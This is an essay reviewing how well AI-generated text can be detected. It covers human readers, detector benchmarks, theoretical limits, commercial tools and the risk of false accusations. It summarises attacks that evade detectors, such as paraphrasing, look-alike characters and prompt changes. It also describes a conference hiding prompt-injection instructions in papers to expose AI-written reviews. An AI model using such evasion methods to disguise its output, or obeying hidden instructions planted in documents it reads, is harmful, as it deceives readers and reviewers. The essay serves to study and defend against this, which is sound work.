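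The oldest models labelled almost all text as human-written, those of 2024–25 more often mistook human writing for LLM output, and most of the 2026 models rarely made either mistake. Models were not consistently better at recognising their own text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest score, 93.9%, on its own. Text from newer models was generally harder to detect, and Claude Opus 4.7's was the hardest.

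These scores probably overstate the newest models' ability somewhat. The human texts came from a public dataset released in 2024, so some of them may have been in the models' training data. The writing models were also not told to avoid detection.

### Human readers

Wu and colleagues say that people do only slightly better than chance at recognising machine text, but the evidence in their survey limits this claim to readers without aids or practice. GLTR, a tool that colours each word by its rank in a model's predictions, raised readers' detection rate from 54% to 72%. Readers also did better after seeing examples, especially with longer texts, and improved over time when they had an incentive.

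Regular use of chatbots may give people practice in recognising generated text. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid freelancers to judge whether 300 articles were written by a person or a language model. The articles came in five batches, each with 30 from American newspapers and magazines and 30 that a model generated from the title, subtitle and length of a real article. For each article, the readers gave a verdict, a confidence rating and a written explanation. They never learned whether they were right.

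Four readers who didn't use language models for writing caught 56.7% of the machine articles in the first batch but also flagged about half of the human ones. They did no better than chance, yet rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. Five readers who often used such models for writing caught 92.7% of the machine articles and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human ones. When these five voted on all 300 articles, the majority was wrong about one.

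The later batches were meant to be harder. In one, GPT-4o paraphrased the machine articles. For the last, the researchers turned the five readers' clues into a guidebook and told OpenAI's o1-pro to avoid everything in it. The table shows the share of machine articles that the five readers' vote and several detectors each identified.

| Method | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o, paraphrased | o1-pro | o1-pro with guidebook |
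|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of five readers | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Pangram | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 96.7% | 100% | 76.7% | 46.7% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 100% | 96.7% | 56.7% | 86.7% | 23.3% |
| Binoculars | 100% | 93.3% | 60.0% | 73.3% | 6.7% |
| RADAR | 66.7% | 0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |

No detector in the table flagged more than two of the 30 human articles in any batch. The statistics-based detectors did well on plain output but badly on disguised text. RADAR did surprisingly badly for a detector built to withstand paraphrasing. It had been trained on much older models and missed every article by Claude.

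The vote succeeded, but individual readers differed widely. One caught only 16.7% of o1-pro's articles and none of those written with the guidebook, because the reader took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. One teacher's judgment, even if that teacher is good at spotting ChatGPT's writing, is therefore much weaker evidence than the vote of a panel of five.

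The study also gives little evidence of how common such skill is. The researchers found one outstanding reader among their first five and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. The vote produced no false alarms on 150 human articles, but that result is compatible with an underlying false positive rate of up to about 2%. The human articles were also professionally edited American journalism, which may be easier to tell from machine text than student essays are.

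Vocabulary was the most common clue, appearing in 53.1% of the explanations. Sentence structure, including the habit of listing things in threes, appeared in 35.9%. Readers also mentioned flawless grammar, a lack of originality, and quotations in which every expert sounds the same. One reader noticed recurring names. An Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. The inexperienced readers tended to suspect any fancy word or neutral tone, and wrongly expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines.

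Such clues go out of date as models change, and they can lead readers to accuse people who like the same words as the models. Readers cited vocabulary in 31% of their explanations for false alarms, typically because a human author had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". Still, a written explanation gives an accused writer something to answer, unlike a score alone. At the study's rate of $2 per reader, a panel of five costs $10 per article. A university could afford that for a disputed essay, but an online forum could not afford it for every post.

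## How often are detectors wrong, and what should rest on their verdicts?

Besides M4, Wu and colleagues cite other evidence that detectors do badly on unfamiliar subjects and source models. In some experiments, DetectGPT, GLTR and fine-tuned RoBERTa classifiers lost much of their accuracy on new subjects, and some classifiers did barely better than guessing. Classifiers tend to cope with a larger or smaller version of a familiar model but struggle with models from another family. Detectors are also weak in other languages, since most developers have targeted only one.

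Some writers also alter machine text on purpose to escape detection. The survey gives these measurements, most of them from 2023 or earlier:

| Attack | What changes | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | Single words | Performance fell by more than 18% for a fine-tuned classifier and 25% for DetectGPT |
| Character-level | Spelling, or letters swapped for look-alikes | Recall of neural detectors fell from 97.4% to 22.7% with misspellings and 0.3% with look-alikes |
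| Prompt | The instructions to the model | AUROC fell by 0.54 on average |
| Training | The model itself | AUROC of an OpenAI detector fell from 0.84 to 0.62 |

Wu and colleagues count paraphrasing among the most effective attacks on detectors. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) used software to reword machine-written passages of about 300 tokens up to five times. The AUROC of zero-shot detectors fell from 0.965 to 0.252. At a false positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector caught all of the passages before rewording and 60% afterward.

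The rewording damaged the text somewhat. Human raters gave 89% of the paraphrases high marks for grammar or general quality, but only 77% for keeping the content. That loss matters less to a spammer than to a student whose essay will be graded.

One proposed defence is for the developer to store everything its model writes and search those records for a close match to the text being checked. Repeated paraphrasing cut the accuracy of this method from 100% to below 60%, and storing users' conversations raises privacy problems.

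### DetectRL-X

Junchao Wu has since helped build two collections of texts for testing these warnings. DetectRL (2024) has 235,000 texts, all in English. Its successor, *DETECTRL-X* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 3.46 million texts in eight languages and six kinds of writing, from academic papers to marketing copy. The human texts date from before 2022, and the machine texts were generated with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Max.

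The team tested twelve detectors, nine statistics-based and three neural-based. The table gives scores for five of them. Each is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding machine text and one for finding human text.

| Detector | Familiar conditions | New subjects | Paraphrased | Altered characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa classifier | 99.95 | 94.76 | 77.32 | 97.92 |
| mDeBERTa classifier | 99.96 | 96.04 | 73.43 | 98.26 |
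| GECScore | 83.22 | 81.69 | 38.01 | 31.02 |
| Binoculars | 75.87 | 75.54 | 53.48 | 45.62 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 54.22 | 53.69 | 42.89 | 30.88 |

The survey's warning about paraphrasing holds up well. Its warning about altered characters now applies mainly to statistics-based detectors, since the two best classifiers lost only about two points. Detectors' scores fell less when the text came from a new source model than when it covered a new subject. The XLM-RoBERTa classifier, which ranked first overall, scored 99.19 on text from models absent from its training data, though all four models belong to roughly the same generation.

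GECScore did much worse than the survey's praise for it would suggest.

Many detectors became useless once the team limited false positives to 1%. On text with altered characters, six of the nine statistics-based detectors then scored between 33.1 and 33.8, about the same as labelling every text human. With equal numbers of human and machine texts, that approach would score 66.7 for finding human text and 0 for finding machine text, an average of 33.3.

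The classifiers had an advantage in this test because they trained on two thirds of the same collection. A score of 99.95 is therefore a best case, and a university shouldn't expect it on its students' essays. The four source models are also well behind the best models of late 2026, whose text is generally harder to detect.

### Is there a limit in principle?

Sadasivan and colleagues also asked how well the best possible detector could do. Their answer depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and machine text. TV is the largest difference, over all possible sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that a machine text does. It is 0 if people and models are equally likely to produce any given text, and 1 if they never produce the same text.

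For any detector, the false positive rate and the false negative rate add up to at least 1 − TV. It follows that

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

If the total variation distance between human and machine text is 0.2, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68. A detector with a false positive rate of 1% would then miss at least 79% of machine texts.

Sadasivan and colleagues expect total variation distance (TV) to shrink as models improve or as people train them to imitate particular writers. The inequality is sound, but it doesn't establish how large TV is today, which is very hard to measure for real text.

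Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* that the limit applies to a single sample. With more samples from the same source, the statistical distance between human and machine text grows towards 1, unless the two are exactly alike.

Suppose 60% of a model's sentences have some feature and 40% of people's do, so the total variation distance (TV) for this feature is 0.2. A single sentence is weak evidence of which wrote it. But in samples of 100 independent sentences, the model would average 60 with the feature and a person 40, each with a standard deviation of about 5. A cut-off of 50 would then misclassify about 2% of the samples.

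The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account, which may supply hundreds of posts. A teacher has one essay, and although a longer essay helps, its sentences are not independent samples. Chakraborty and colleagues also assume the best possible detector, which uses the exact probability that a person would write each text and the exact probability that the model would, and nobody has those probabilities.

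### Tests of commercial detectors

The detectors that institutions buy do much better than most of those in DetectRL-X. Jabarian and Imas tested Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai on 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and on counterparts written by four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Across six kinds of writing, Pangram's false positive rate never exceeded 0.75%. GPTZero and Originality.ai stayed below 2.5% and did worst on short reviews. An open RoBERTa detector wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages.

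For any one model and kind of text, Pangram missed at most 2% of the machine-written texts, GPTZero at most 7% and Originality.ai at most about 5%. Pangram was also robust to a commercial tool that rewrites machine text to look human, while the other two were vulnerable.

These error rates are somewhat lower than a customer should expect, because Jabarian and Imas chose a separate threshold for each detector and each kind of writing, using the same passages they then tested the detectors on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels. A customer can't tune a detector this way because they don't know in advance which passages an LLM wrote. However, Pangram's error rates on medium and long passages stayed close to zero when Jabarian and Imas set the thresholds independently.

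They also sensibly suggest that an institution buying a detector first decide what false positive rate it can tolerate, say 0.5%, and then compare how much machine text each product finds within that cap. Pangram was the only one to meet a 0.5% cap without missing much more machine text.

The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions on sale in June 2026 on text from three newer models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and on human writing. The human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 established writers. The models wrote 297 passages from simple prompts and another 297 in the style of a particular author.

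| Detector | Human passages wrongly flagged | Plain machine text missed | Style imitations missed | Scientific imitations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0 of 495 | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| GPTZero | 0 of 495 | 1% | 11% | 24% |
| Originality.ai | 19 of 495 | 0.3% | 18% | 29% |

In Epoch AI's tests, Originality.ai flagged one in ten human-written fiction passages as AI-generated, and these made up 16 of its 19 false positives. Pangram missed 48% of Gemini's imitations of scientific writing and 10% of all imitations. These misses include verdicts of "mixed" authorship, and excluding them lowers the overall miss rate to 6%. Epoch AI did not test paraphrasing tools or manual editing.

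These results suggest that human and machine text still differ substantially. If Pangram's error rates on the imitations are really about 0% and 10%, TV for passages of this kind must be at least 0.9. So the theoretical limit does not yet constrain the best detectors, at least at 500 words.

If a detector's actual false positive rate were 0.6%, it would still judge 495 passages without an error about one time in twenty. The passages also came from only 99 writers, five from each. If a detector tends to misjudge either all of a writer's work or none of it, the test amounts to 99 cases, and a rate of 3% would also fit the result.

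### From error rates to accusations

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which models wrote 10%. A detector that finds 90% of machine text and has a false positive rate of 1% will correctly flag 900 essays and falsely flag 90. One flag in eleven is wrong. The proportion gets worse if fewer students cheat:

| Machine-written essays | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are wrong |
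|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 900 | 9 | 1% |
| 2% | 1% | 180 | 98 | 35% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 180 | 10 | 5% |

The university doesn't know which row applies to it, because it doesn't know how many students cheat and usually doesn't know the detector's false positive rate on its own students' essays.

The risk also adds up over a degree. At a false-positive rate of 1%, and if errors are independent, a student who honestly writes 40 essays has about a one-in-three chance of being flagged at least once. Running a second detector gives limited extra protection, because detectors that rely on similar features often make the same mistakes.

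Detectors may also wrongly flag some groups of writers more often than others. Wu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Liang and colleagues, who found that leading detectors did worse on English texts by non-native speakers. This is likely because writers with a smaller vocabulary choose more predictable words, which lowers perplexity. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2024 papers that suggest detectors are biased against second-language and neurodivergent writers.

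The low error rates of newer detectors are weak evidence of how often they would wrongly flag a second-language student's essay. Epoch AI used writing by well-known authors, and Jabarian and Imas break down their false positives by kind of writing. A university could run a detector on its own students' essays from before ChatGPT and compare the false positive rates for native and non-native speakers. To be reasonably sure that each group's rate is below 0.1%, it would need about 3,000 essays from each group with no false flags.

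### Counting machine text in large collections

Detectors are much more useful for estimating how much of a large collection is machine-written. Nobody has to know which verdicts are wrong, only how often they are wrong:

true share = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the first row of the table above, the detector flags 990 of 10,000 essays, or 9.9%. The formula gives (0.099 − 0.01) / (0.9 − 0.01) = 0.10, the correct share, even though 90 of the flags are false.

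A researcher suspected that models had written some of the reviews of his paper for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference. Pangram then scanned all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews submitted for the 2026 conference, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025), which summarises a report in *Nature*. Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated and found signs of AI use in more than half.

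Pangram first ran its detector on reviews from 2022 as a control. It mistook about 1 in 1,000 for lightly edited text and none for fully generated text. Even if the main scan had mislabeled 1 in 1,000 human reviews as fully generated, that would explain at most 76 of the 15,899 reviews given that label. These figures come from Pangram, which sells the detector.

The organisers of another AI conference, NeurIPS (2026), checked Pangram's results when it flagged a surprisingly high share of their position papers. For comparison, they ran it on papers that a similar conference had accepted in 2022, before ChatGPT.

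Suvanto and colleagues studied 4,209 written statements from the British parliament and 13,565 motions from the Swedish one. They trained a simple classifier that adds up weights for words and word pairs, so a reader can see what led to each verdict. It flagged one text in each country's earliest period, before ChatGPT existed, and 2.1% of the British texts and 6.5% of the Swedish ones in the most recent period. None of the texts that mentioned AI tools disclosed using one.

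Results for single paragraphs are less certain. The share of British statements with at least one flagged paragraph rose from 2.4% in 2021 to 15.5% in early 2026. But it had already reached 3.5% in 2022, when ChatGPT was available only for the last month. The false positive rate can therefore change from year to year, so subtracting a fixed baseline gives only a rough estimate. The overall rise is still too large to be explained by such changes.

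### Acting on a single verdict

A parliament can publish such an estimate without accusing any member, but editors, employers and teachers have to decide about one person. Ruberry (2026), in *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram*, reports that people credit Pangram with helping to sink a lucrative book deal and exposing AI use at *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal*.

NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes how a prospective client wrote to the ghostwriter Sally McGraw that several detectors had flagged her writing sample. McGraw says she wrote it herself. The client hired someone else and told NPR that the decision came down to experience and fit. McGraw has since given up em dashes and now leaves out some commas on purpose, a harm from detection that error rates don't measure.

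The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, has compared the resulting atmosphere to witch hunts. Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, doesn't screen manuscripts with detectors but thinks some could help overwhelmed editors, provided they check the findings. He told NPR that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". That is a good rule for a magazine, which can turn down a story without giving a reason, but a university needs to give a reason for failing a student.

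Institutions can look for better evidence than a detector's score. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires authors to review other submissions and bans them from using AI to do it. Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use* describes how the organisers hid text in the papers instructing any AI to include telltale phrases in its review. A reviewer who reads the paper won't see the instruction and is very unlikely to use the phrases by chance.

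The conference rejected just under 500 papers, about 2% of all submissions, for violating its review policy, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conferences use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026). The hidden prompts work only as long as reviewers don't expect them. Some scientists objected to their use, though an organiser reports "overwhelming support".

Another option is to interview the authors. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, was about to reject ten papers without review and invited their authors to talk about the work. *AI代写论文露馅？* (机器之心, 2026) reports that authors met him about seven of the papers, and that for three they could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol meant. He rejected all ten. Because these papers were already facing rejection, they are weak evidence about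 submissions in general. Still, for most journals and universities it matters more whether authors understand their work than who chose the words, and an interview tests that understanding directly. It also gives an honest author a chance to respond.

### Text by a person and a model

The survey proposes labeling machine-written text but regulating AI-revised text lightly. To apply this proposal, a detector would have to distinguish human-written, machine-written and AI-revised text. Wu, Liu and colleagues tried this, using human texts that Qwen-Max had polished, expanded or condensed as the AI-revised text.

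The mDeBERTa classifier, the best of the twelve on this task, scored 96.8 under familiar conditions but 79.2 on new subjects and 76.3 on new languages. With false positives limited to 1%, those last two scores fell to 61.5 and 59.2. The classifier also did better on longer passages, scoring about 66 on passages of 64 tokens and 97 on passages of 512.

Detecting that a model had some part in a text is easier. In a study of 160 academic papers reported by NPR, Pangram found AI use in 37 of the 40 papers that combined human and machine writing, and in 37 of the 40 in which a person had rewritten machine text. But the proposed rule would treat many of those papers differently depending on who contributed the substance, which detecting AI use doesn't establish.

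Even when we know exactly how a text was written, it can be hard to say whether it counts as human or machine-written. In DetectRL-X, a human text that a model has expanded counts as AI-revised. But if a person writes three sentences and a model turns them into three pages, most readers would probably call the result machine-written.

The proposal makes more sense as a rule for disclosure, since authors know what they did. It protects people who use a model to correct their grammar and requires only a label from the others, but many don't supply one. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes three papers he was sent for review within two months and judged to be largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required a disclosure, which was missing or incomplete each time, and the editors told him they would not act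 on this. Munger relied on his own reading, so he may be wrong about a paper.

As his title says, he thinks editors should reject such papers because they are bad. Journals can do this without determining who wrote a paper. Schools can't judge work by quality alone, because a good essay written by a model gives a teacher no evidence of what the student has learned.
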